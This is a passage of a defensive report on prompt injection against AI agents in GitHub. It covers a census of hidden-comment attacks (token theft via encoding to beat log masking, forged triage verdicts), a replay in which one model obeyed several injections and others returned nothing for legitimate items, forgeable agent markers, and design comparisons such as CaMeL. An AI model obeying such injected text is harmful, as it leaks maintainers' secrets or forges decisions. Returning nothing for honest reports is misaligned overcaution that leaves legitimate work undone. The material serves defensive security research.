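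### Whom the attackers addressed and what they wanted

Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues and 4 in pull requests. Seventeen addressed a triage bot, five an agent in a project's automated jobs, and two a code reviewer. The remaining 19 addressed any agent that read them.

Nineteen attacks, including all 17 on triage bots, were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the search software company Elastic. These companies were among the first to run such bots in public, and some pay bounties for security flaws, which may also attract attention.

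| Goal | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steal secrets that the agent can reach | 19 | A false update to the Codex labeller's instructions, asking it to contact an outside server and print environment variables |
| Use the agent for another task | 16 | A demand that any agent working on the issue first follow the author's account and star its repositories |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | A false note telling a triage bot that someone has already reviewed the issue |

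One account made 11 of the 16 attacks in the middle row by filing the same bait in 11 of its own repositories on a single day. Of the 32 attacks outside that group of 11, 24 addressed a specific bot that the project ran.

Nine attacks named the victim's real tools or output fields, which the attackers must have looked up in the project's workflow files, an easy task because those files are public. The most elaborate arrived in Google's Gemini CLI repository in July 2026, hidden inside an ordinary-looking report about API keys with special characters. The attacker told the bot that looks for duplicate issues that it was in a maintenance mode, and directed it to use its shell to encode the workflow's token and store it under a name resembling its normal output. GitHub masks secrets that appear in logs, but encoding defeats the masking, so any later step that printed the stored value would have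 exposed the token.

The attack on the Codex labeller was cruder and may have been harmless. If OpenAI's default sandbox was still in place that April, it would have blocked the connection to the attacker's server even if the model had complied.

In Microsoft's agent-framework repository, a triage model decides whether an issue may pass a gate. A hidden note claimed that the issue had already passed review and told the model to return the values that the gate accepts. This was a real attempt at the prompt-to-script pattern that Wang and colleagues described. Similarly, three issues in a Microsoft Azure repository contained false triage instructions that would have changed the labels on an unrelated pull request and concealed the change.

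One attacker reached a coding agent through a Discord bot. The owner of a small Discord game lets the bot turn players' suggestions into GitHub issues, which the agent implements. One player suggested a command that would also award that player a million points, and asked the agent to keep this part secret during review. The bot used its own repository access to submit the suggestion, and the agent had permission to write the code.

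It is hard to tell criminals from researchers in this collection. Six of the attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran. Nakibly and Babo still count these probes because the services can receive real secrets. Among the attack authors' accounts that still existed, the median age at the time of the attack was 2.8 years, and only two were less than a month old.

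Microsoft (2026) also reported in June seeing injection attempts in public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors, including one attempt in an HTML comment, which supports the finding that real attempts occur. Google mostly found pranks and experiments on the open web, with little use of the techniques researchers had published. The attackers on GitHub who studied their target's workflow were evidently better prepared.

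### Replaying the attacks against five models

The census does not show whether any of the 43 attacks succeeded. Nakibly and Babo replayed them offline to find out whether they could have.

The researchers gave each model the title and raw text of an item, and a short prompt for the kind of agent the attacker had addressed. The model could call a shell, a file reader, a labelling tool and a commenting tool, all of which were dummies that only recorded its requests. The researchers ran every item a second time with the HTML comments removed, which made 430 runs across five models. They counted a model as complying only if it took the injected action and did not take it when the hidden text was missing.

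| Model | Complied, of 43 | Returned no answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, complied with 19 per cent of the attacks, fully in seven cases and partly in one. Seven of these eight successes were among the 17 attacks on triage bots, so the rate for those bots was higher, at 41 per cent. Small, fast models are a natural choice for a bot that runs on every new issue.

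Luna followed four of the eight instructions to forge a verdict but only four of the 19 instructions to steal secrets. A likely reason is that applying a label is part of a triage bot's normal work, whereas sending environment variables to an unknown server is not.

The other four models never complied. Opus and Sonnet often returned nothing instead, which leaves the legitimate task undone. Opus also returned nothing for six of the items after the researchers removed the hidden text, apparently because of something in the visible text. A missing label on an attacker's own issue is a small loss, but a project might mind more if its bot returned nothing for honest security reports.

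Khodayari and colleagues ran a similar experiment with injections from web pages. Smaller models complied in up to 8 per cent of cases when they received a page as plain text, and in about 1 per cent or less when they also received its structure. Those models summarized pages, whereas Luna had tools and a triage task, so Luna's higher figure does not mean that attackers on GitHub write better injections.

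The replay shows that text strangers actually posted can steer a current model that a project might plausibly use. It is weak evidence that the other four models are safe, because each model answered each item only once. If the 43 attacks were independent trials, a model that resisted all of them could still comply with as many as 8 per cent of similar attacks. The real uncertainty is larger because eleven of the attacks are copies of one bait issue.

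The setting was also artificial. The researchers wrote their own prompts instead of using the projects' workflows, and judged multi-step attacks by the first step alone. At least four of the attacks addressed bots in the Gemini CLI repository, but none of the five models tested was a Gemini model. The models were newer than many of the attacks, so a bot that encountered one of these texts in March may have run on a weaker model.

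Finally, a real attacker can revise a failed attempt, which a replay with fixed wording does not test. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of small models that researchers had trained to resist injection. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time. Attackers that rewrote their text over about 250 tries succeeded in up to 10 per cent of 40 deliberately difficult cases. Filing 250 issues would attract attention, but an outsider could rehearse on a private copy of the workflow first, as Khan did with Cline's.

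### What happens when a filter removes hidden text

No model complied once the researchers removed the HTML comments. The design guaranteed this result, because all 43 attacks were in HTML comments. A filter that removes comments would have stopped these attacks, but an attacker who knew about the filter could write the same instruction in visible text.

GitHub uses such a filter for its Copilot cloud agent. According to its documentation, the agent does not receive text entered as an HTML comment or any comment posted by someone without write access. Guan's April attack on GitHub's Copilot agent reached the model through an HTML comment, so the filter either was added later or missed that case.

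Most of the hidden texts in the census serve some purpose for the people who run the project, so removing all hidden text would also remove useful instructions. In 345 cases the text restricts agents. The OpenHands projects, for example, tell agents not to edit a section of the pull request form in which a person must vouch for the testing. A few such texts are traps, like the request that automated contributors add robot emojis to the title. Another 374 texts steer what an agent writes, and 43 of these ask an AI reviewer to write in Japanese.

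Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author, so that the agent receives hidden text from the project's members and bots but not from outsiders.

Template text complicates this rule because it appears in an outsider's issue under the outsider's name. A filter could keep hidden comments that exactly match the project's template and delete the rest. Its matching would have to be stricter than the census's, or an attacker could add an instruction to a genuine template comment. For a bot that only labels issues, deleting every hidden comment from outsiders is probably simpler and does little harm.

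### Visible attacks and other omissions

The census counts only hidden text, so it excludes attacks in visible titles, such as the issue title Khan used against Cline's bot and the pull request title Guan used. It also excludes visible descriptions, commit messages and agents' configuration files. One in 3.3 million is therefore a minimum for attacks on GitHub's agents.

Nobody knows how many visible attacks there are. Attackers have a good reason to hide the text, because a maintainer who notices it can stop the bot or warn others. Hiding it is not essential, though, because a triage bot may act within minutes, before any maintainer has opened the issue. In the keyword trial, seven of 123 candidates survived review, which is weak evidence that visible injections with familiar wording are uncommon. A search for familiar phrases could easily have missed Khan's title, which imitated an error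 message.

The months before June 2026 are also thinly covered. Datadog describes an account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent and opened 16 pull requests and two issues across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March. None of the census's 43 attacks dates from those four days. The campaign may have used methods that the census excludes, such as commands aimed at a workflow with no AI in it. But GH Archive has omitted pull request descriptions since October 2025, so the census could not have found an injection in them.

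### Rare attempts and the damage from one success

The rate per item is a poor measure of the risk to a particular project, because most of the 143 million items are in repositories where attackers have nothing to gain or no agent reads the items. The Gemini CLI repository received four of the attacks between March and August 2026, and Microsoft's agent-framework received three within ten days in July. Maintainers of these projects can expect an attempt every few months, even without counting attempts in visible text.

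Even a model that usually resists may not be safe enough under repeated attempts. If each attack had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of four would succeed would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is illustrative, but the replay does not rule out that rate for the models that never complied.

The damage then depends on what the bot can access. If it can only apply harmless labels, its maintainers could reasonably decide that one attempt every few years does not justify much effort. That low rate is a weaker reason to limit the effort when the bot could expose publishing credentials, as Cline's could.

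Hidden attacks also stay readable for a long time. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online and unchanged. Seven of the eight deleted ones were bait issues whose author had removed the repositories. Only one of the attacked projects, Microsoft's wassette, had deleted the text. Closing an issue leaves its text in place, so a bot that searches old issues for duplicates could read the attack months later, perhaps after its operators had switched to a cheaper model.

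The census does not show attacks becoming more frequent. The crawl found 15 in June, 11 of which were the bait issues, then 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. These numbers are too small to establish a trend in either direction. Over the same months, the rate of all hidden text addressed to agents more than doubled, almost entirely because projects had begun writing it for their own agents.

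### Markers that anyone can imitate

Two-thirds of the findings, 1,519 texts in 178 projects, are markers that projects use to coordinate their own agents. Nakibly and Babo had not expected this category. They included a marker only if they could show that the project had written it and that an AI model, or a script serving one, read it.

Most markers are messages between agents. In a project called aidevops, several agents look for issues to work on. To claim one, an agent posts a hidden comment with its name, the time and a random number, waits eight seconds and reads the thread again. The first claim wins, and the other agents leave the issue alone. Because the agents coordinate through the thread, the project does not need a separate database.

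The practice is growing quickly from a small base. In new issues and pull requests, the rate of such markers rose from 1.9 per million in June to 10.1 in September, and the number of projects using them rose from 11 to 69. Five projects account for more than half of the markers, and the typical repository that uses them has one star. The true number must be much higher than 1,519, since almost half of these markers were in comments, which the census covered only through the incomplete archive.

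Anyone who can comment on an issue can type the same marker. A forged claim in aidevops might keep the agents away from an issue. Forging any of 47 markers in ten other projects would be more serious, because they record that someone has approved a change, that it is ready to merge or that a check may be skipped. Suppose an agent merges any pull request whose thread contains an approval marker, without checking who posted it. A contributor who isn't allowed to merge could copy the marker from an earlier thread and post it under their own pull request, and the agent would use its own permission to merge it for them.

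Such a marker has the same weakness as the file name in Hardy's story, since anyone who can spell it can use it.

Nakibly and Babo did not examine whether the programs that read the markers check the author, so it is unknown whether the ten projects are open to this attack. They found no attack that copied a marker in real use. The false note in Microsoft's agent-framework repository came closest, but its author had invented the format.

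This weakness has a straightforward fix, unlike prompt injection in general. GitHub records who wrote each comment and their role in the project, so a script can ignore markers from strangers. Scripts read 533 of the 1,519 markers and could make this check themselves. AI models read the other 986, and for those the surrounding software should remove strangers' markers before the text reaches the model. Asking the model to check the author would be less reliable, since Choi and colleagues got Claude Code to attribute a stranger's comment to a maintainer.

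Nakibly and Babo prefer permission to depend on a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label that no triage bot may apply.

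## Three designs for a triage bot, compared

A project that expects an attack every few months can compare designs for its triage bot by assuming that the model fully obeys an attacker's instructions. Suppose the small image library receives a report of a crash on large files. Most of the text describes the crash, but one passage contains requests for the bot to run a program from an outside site, copy any secrets it finds into a comment, and change the labels on somebody else's issue. Researchers and attackers have already aimed requests like these at real triage bots or copies of them.

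The damage depends on how the maintainers built the bot. In design A, a single agent with shell access reads the report. In design B, a model without tools reads the report and returns one label, which a script checks against a fixed list. In design C, one model plans the work without seeing the report, another reads the report but has no tools, and ordinary software carries out the plan.

| What the attacker wants | Design A | Design B | Design C |
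|---|---|---|---|
| Run a program | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Publish the runner's secrets | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Relabel somebody else's issue | Possible | Blocked | Blocked, if a policy fixes the issue number |
| Get the wrong label on this report | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Put false statements in the bot's reply | Possible | The bot doesn't reply | Possible |

### Design A: one agent with a shell

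Cline's bot followed design A. The model reads the report and calls the shell, which starts the outside program on the runner. That program can then use the workflow's token, the key to the model provider's account and anything else the machine can reach. The bot can also relabel the other issue, because its token covers every issue in the repository.

No component outside the model checks whether the maintainers wanted any of this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorized. It advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts, but design A gives them no way to check this.

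Maintainers still have good reasons to give the bot a shell, so that it can try to reproduce the crash, look for its cause and test whether an older version has the same problem. A sandbox and a narrower token would limit the damage from an attack, but whether the attack works depends on the model.

### Design B: one label from a fixed list

In design B, the model can answer only with one of 12 labels. A script written by the maintainers compares the answer with the list, takes the issue number from GitHub's record of the event and applies the label. If the answer is not on the list, the script leaves the issue for a person.

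The obedient model cannot run the program, and its input contains no secrets to copy. It cannot relabel the other issue either, because the script never takes an issue number from the model. The attacker can only choose which label the bot puts on the attacker's own report.

The bot chooses among 12 options for each report, so a report gives an attacker at most log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits of influence over the bot's action. An attacker who files a hundred reports can influence a hundred such choices, each about one of those reports.

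Bits measure how many outcomes the attacker can choose between, not how much the choice matters. If one label is "security" and another is "question", the label may determine whether anyone reads the report this month. An attacker who knows of a serious flaw could describe it vaguely, get the bot to label the report a question, and hope that maintainers later close honest reports as duplicates. The risk is more direct if the bot reruns after every comment, because a stranger's comment could then relabel an honest report.

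In the GitInject tests, removing tools similarly stopped credential theft but not misleading reviews. Maintainers can reduce the remaining risk by keeping outsiders' comments from the model and reading a sample of the reports the bot marks as unimportant. Design B also does much less than design A, since it cannot investigate the crash or write a helpful reply.

### Design C: a planner that never reads the report

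Design C follows CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on Willison's suggestion, in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), to divide an assistant between two models. A privileged model has the tools and receives only the user's request, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's answers by name without receiving their contents.

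*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in this arrangement. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes to find the address, but if an attacker has tampered with them, it may return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model never read a hostile instruction.

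CaMeL deals with this by adding an interpreter. The privileged model, acting as planner, writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks these records against policies written in advance. In Bob's case, the interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes, so it can ask the user before sending anything to an unfamiliar address.

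Debenedetti and colleagues call these records capabilities, and CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning". The records are closer to the origin tracking that Rajani and colleagues studied than to the capabilities in Hardy's remedy, which identify a resource and grant permission to use it.

A triage bot's planner would see the maintainers' standing instructions and a list of tools. Suppose the instructions tell the bot to label each report, find the relevant code and post a reply that points to it. The planner could write a program with these steps:

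| Step | Who can influence the result | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the new issue | The stranger | Always allowed |
| Ask the quarantined reader for a label | The stranger | The answer must be on the list |
| Apply the label | The stranger, through the choice of label | The issue number must come from GitHub's event record |
| Ask the reader which function crashed | The stranger | The answer must be a single name |
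| Search the code for that name | The stranger and the code's authors | Only approved repositories |
| Ask the reader to draft a reply | The stranger and the code's authors | The reader has no tools |
| Post the reply | The stranger and the code's authors | Everyone who can see the issue must be allowed to read every source of the reply |

The hostile passage cannot make the bot run the outside program, because the plan contains no such step. The reader may return an instruction to run it, but the interpreter treats that instruction as ordinary text. The reader has no access to the runner's secrets, and the policy on issue numbers protects the other issue.

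The policy on posting would also prevent a leak like the one in GitLost. If the search covered a private repository, the interpreter would record that the draft reply drew on it and would not post the reply publicly. GitHub's safe outputs let such a comment through because comments were a permitted output type.

However, the attacker still controls what the reader reads. They can influence the label, as in design B, and put false statements in the reply. A reply posted under the project's name might recommend a malicious package, and another user might install it. The interpreter records that the recommendation came from a stranger, but the description of the crash came from a stranger too, so a policy against posting anything influenced by a stranger would block every useful reply.

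If a project only needs labels, the first three steps of this program are enough, and they amount to design B. The maintainers could write those steps once by hand. Having a planner rewrite them for every report would add expense without making the bot safer. Design C is more useful when the task varies, for instance when a maintainer can ask the bot to do different things with an issue.

### What CaMeL guarantees

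CaMeL's main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted text cannot add steps to the plan. In design A, the model chooses each action after reading both the maintainers' request *u* and the untrusted data *d*, so any action may depend on *d*. In design C, the planner computes a program *P* from *u* alone, and the interpreter runs *P* on *d*. The data can affect which path the interpreter takes through *P*, but the planner wrote every path before the system read *d*.

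Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, distinguish control-flow integrity from data-flow security, where untrusted text cannot manipulate the values that tools receive or the conditions that decide which path the program takes. Separating the planner from the reader provides only control-flow integrity. Data-flow security depends on the policies, so a project with careless policies may have very little of it.

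Branch steering is an attack that stays within the plan. Suppose the planner includes a step that alerts the security team if the reader considers a report serious. An attacker who gets the reader to answer "no" can prevent the alert without adding any step to the plan.

Foerster and colleagues demonstrated branch steering on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. In one attack, an agent clicked an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice and went to the attacker's site. The agents' plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo, so an attacker had many more choices to influence. A triage bot's plan would probably be closer to the AgentDojo plans.

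*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes COBRA, a defence that checks an agent's requests to websites and tools. The paper leaves open how COBRA could check the meaning of free-form text, such as a bot's reply to a bug report.

Foerster and colleagues note that the design has fundamental difficulty with tasks in which untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions. This is common in bug reports, which often include steps to reproduce the problem. The planner cannot see those steps, so it cannot plan for them in detail. It could write a program that follows whatever steps the reader returns, but then the stranger who filed the report would again be choosing the bot's actions.

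According to Willison, Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users also have to write and maintain the policies. Willison doubts that most people can do this well. A triage bot is an easier case than a personal assistant, since the maintainers can write a few policies for a few tools and apply them to every report.

### When one CaMeL agent instructs another

Some projects have one agent triage a bug and another repair it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL does not protect the whole system.

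The example used three agents, one to coordinate the work, one to read a database and one to send messages. The user wanted a summary of job applicants' details sent to a colleague. A planted entry in the database contained an instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The coordinating agent and the database agent followed their plans correctly, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and planned an email to the outside address as well.

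Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, it can occur in any system where one such agent calls another and some tool returns untrusted data. In such a system, at least one agent can always pass that data to another as part of an instruction.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, separates the instruction from the data when one agent calls another. The second agent's planner receives only the instruction, and the interpreter keeps all tool output out of that instruction. In tests with five models and 949 attacks on each, an average of 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with a separate copy of CaMeL for each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2 per cent may understate the danger, because the attacks came from AgentDojo and were not designed to exploit handovers between agents.

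A triage agent would likewise have to pass its summary of the report to a repair agent as data. The repair agent would still have to plan a repair without reading the description of the bug.

### The cost in completed tasks

An agent that must plan without seeing its data completes fewer tasks, though the measured loss varies widely. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an AgentDojo test in which CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, or 30 per cent. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers ran CaMeL's published code through an adapter, which may have affected the result. Strict origin tracking similarly reduced task completion in tests by Choi and colleagues.

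Peters-Gill and colleagues found a smaller loss when they ran CaMeL without policies. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several agents, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average reduction was 13.4 points. Better models may therefore make the design more practical, but this test measured only the loss from separating the planner from the data. Policies could lower the success rate further by blocking legitimate actions.

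The planner also has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add an exact description of each tool's output to get reasonable results, and they note that CaMeL's original evaluation needed this too. GitHub's well-documented data formats should make this easier for a triage bot.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

If training alone could make a model ignore a stranger's instructions, a project could keep the shell in design A and would need no planner, interpreter or policies. But when the training fails, the attacker can do as much damage as before.

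In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including several that rely on training. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues argue that those tests were too easy because they used fixed lists of known attacks or generic methods, whereas a real attacker would study the defence and adapt.

The automated attacks were adaptive. A language model suggested an attack, a program tried it on the defended model, and the result guided the next suggestion. Most of the 12 defences then failed more than 90 per cent of the time. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist instructions in data, let through 2 per cent of AgentDojo's standard attacks but 96 per cent of the adaptive ones. StruQ, which also relies on training, failed in every case tested.

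Defences without special training did little better. The attack success rate against two methods that mark or repeat parts of the prompt rose from as low as 1 per cent to over 95 per cent. Three of the four filters that scan for injected instructions failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 per cent of the time. The team also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. The automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of a selected set of cases, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

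Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take, so they gave the attacker ample computing power and let some attacks use a filter's own confidence scores as feedback. The results therefore don't predict how often an ordinary vandal would succeed. Five of the researchers had also worked on CaMeL, which was not among the 12 defences tested. The study is strong evidence against relying on training or filters alone, but it does not show that CaMeL would withstand the same attacks.

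### Newer models and repeated attempts

One could reasonably reply that newer models resist far more attacks than the ones in that study. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their 949 attacks without CaMeL, 36.1 per cent succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. They warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark and does not show that the model would resist an attacker who adapts.

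*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In coding tasks, it was 2.51 per cent across all models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the model also concealed it in its final answer, so models may have taken harmful actions more often than these rates suggest.

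The participants had advantages that attackers often lack. They could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. An open-source triage bot gives outsiders many of the same advantages, because its prompt and tools are usually in a public workflow file. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier to fool.

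Successes increased roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. If each attempt independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding, an attacker would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 92 per cent chance in 500. The actual chance depends heavily on the attacker's goal. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and attackers with more time might have succeeded in some of the other 24.

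Attackers can make those attempts on a private copy of the bot, as Khan did with Cline's. If attacks that work on the copy usually work on the original, a bot that rarely fails mainly makes attackers spend longer preparing. This is why Willison argues that blocking 99 per cent of attacks is a failing grade in application security.

A single successful attack may give the attacker publishing credentials in design A but produces only one wrong label in design B, so the same failure rate may be acceptable in B. Training is still worthwhile in B because it reduces the number of wrong labels, but the security of the project's most valuable secrets doesn't depend on it.

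Better models may eventually change this assessment. The figures from Dziemian and colleagues cover only models from 2025, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the organizers have repeated the competition through August 2026 and that developers are sponsoring a public bounty for attacks on production agents. The later rounds and the bounty should give a better picture of current models.

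### Design patterns and Meta's Rule of Two

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that projects need defences in the system around the model, including restrictions on what agents can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had made a similar case in a paper on design patterns. Willison (2025) reports in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that they recommend designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. Design B does this by limiting the bot to 12 labels, and design C by fixing the plan before anyone reads the report. Design A can attempt almost any task, which makes it both useful and dangerous.

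Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for designers. As Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) summarizes it, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

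The rule covers more than Willison's lethal trifecta, which concerns only data theft. An agent that reads strangers' issues and can damage a sensitive system has all three of Meta's properties even if it never leaks anything.

Design A breaks the rule because its agent reads strangers' text, can reach secrets and can run commands. Design B satisfies it because its bot reads untrusted text and changes labels but cannot access anything sensitive. Design C is harder to classify. If it can read private code and post replies, the system as a whole has all three properties, although the reader has no tools and the planner never sees the untrusted text. Under a strict count, design C would fall in the same category as design A, because the count doesn't include the interpreter's checks.

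A diagram in Conffab's summary marks any combination of two properties as "safe". The rule is stated only as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection. This narrower claim is more accurate, because design B satisfies the rule but can still give a serious bug the wrong label.

### A shell with different permissions for each agent

A bot that repairs bugs needs to run tests and edit files, so a fixed list of labels is too restrictive. Bouras and colleagues tested a compromise on coding tasks. Their system, CapScope, divides the work among several agents and gives each one only the permissions its part requires. One agent can run tests but not edit the source code, while another can edit it.

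A malicious test might print an instruction to replace a security key in an ordinary source file. The agent that runs the tests may obey and attempt the edit, but software outside the model blocks it. A single policy for the whole task would have to allow edits to source code, because the repair requires them.

The results support this division. A policy written for the task but shared by all agents let the planted action run in 33 of 75 trials, compared with 3 under CapScope. A conventional list of forbidden files and commands barely helped. The model was often fooled under CapScope too, attempting the planted action in 34 trials, but the restrictions blocked it in all but 3. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md.

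CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 72 without restrictions. Trials averaged 316 seconds instead of 145, partly because agents kept retrying actions it had blocked. The test covered only five small Python bugs and one model, so larger repairs may take longer or need broader permissions. An allowed test command can also run a contributor's code, so the project still needs a sandbox.

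This is more direct evidence about repository bots than CaMeL's own tests, which covered web and email agents but not coding agents, according to Bouras and colleagues. Nobody has yet shown that CaMeL's guarantee works well with the changing plans that debugging requires.

### What a person can approve

According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, a person should supervise any agent that needs all three properties in Meta's rule, for example by approving its actions. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents whose users approve individual commands or risky steps from more autonomous ones whose users review only the finished result. Reviewing only the result would be too late in design A, because the agent could leak a secret before it finished.

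Approving every action takes a lot of attention. If a project received 40 reports a day and its bot needed two approvals for each, the maintainers would face 80 requests a day, nearly all harmless. Willison warns that people who constantly receive requests may start to approve everything, as Invariant Labs found with many users of Claude Desktop.

Maintainers can save their attention for actions that matter. Design B's labels need no approval. In design C, the interpreter can request approval only when a policy would otherwise block an action, and show where the values came from. A maintainer can judge a request to publish text from a private repository more easily than a request to post a comment. Ordinary software should supply these details, because Choi and colleagues showed that a model can repeat a forged author name in its approval request.

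The approval must also cover exactly what will run. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, describes a maintainer who approves a deployment workflow. The workflow file contains a single command, which reads other files that determine which permissions the deployment grants. If someone changes one of those files after the approval, a check on the workflow file still passes, and the command grants permissions the maintainer never saw.

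Ordinary development often produces this situation. Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories and found 542 that changed a file the approved job would read. In 296 of them (55 per cent), the approved file did not change. Hossen chose the repositories because their jobs depend on several files, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

The simplest solution is to approve a specific commit and run exactly that version, so that the approval doesn't cover commits a contributor later adds to the pull request. This works poorly for standing approvals, such as permission to run the test suite whenever the agent needs it, because any change to the repository would cancel them. For those, Hossen recommends recording a fingerprint of every file the job will read. On the repositories in the study, this would have required a new approval after about one commit in ten.

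The difficulty is finding all those files. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to list them, and their lists were complete in 59 of 62 runs. Two of the three incomplete lists were for a deployment with Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from configuration files, and omitted all of the deployment's configuration files. A maintainer could not have told from the records that anything was missing. Hossen therefore recommends that the software checking an approval compute the fingerprints itself and take the list from a source it can verify, such as the deployment tool's record of the files it reads.
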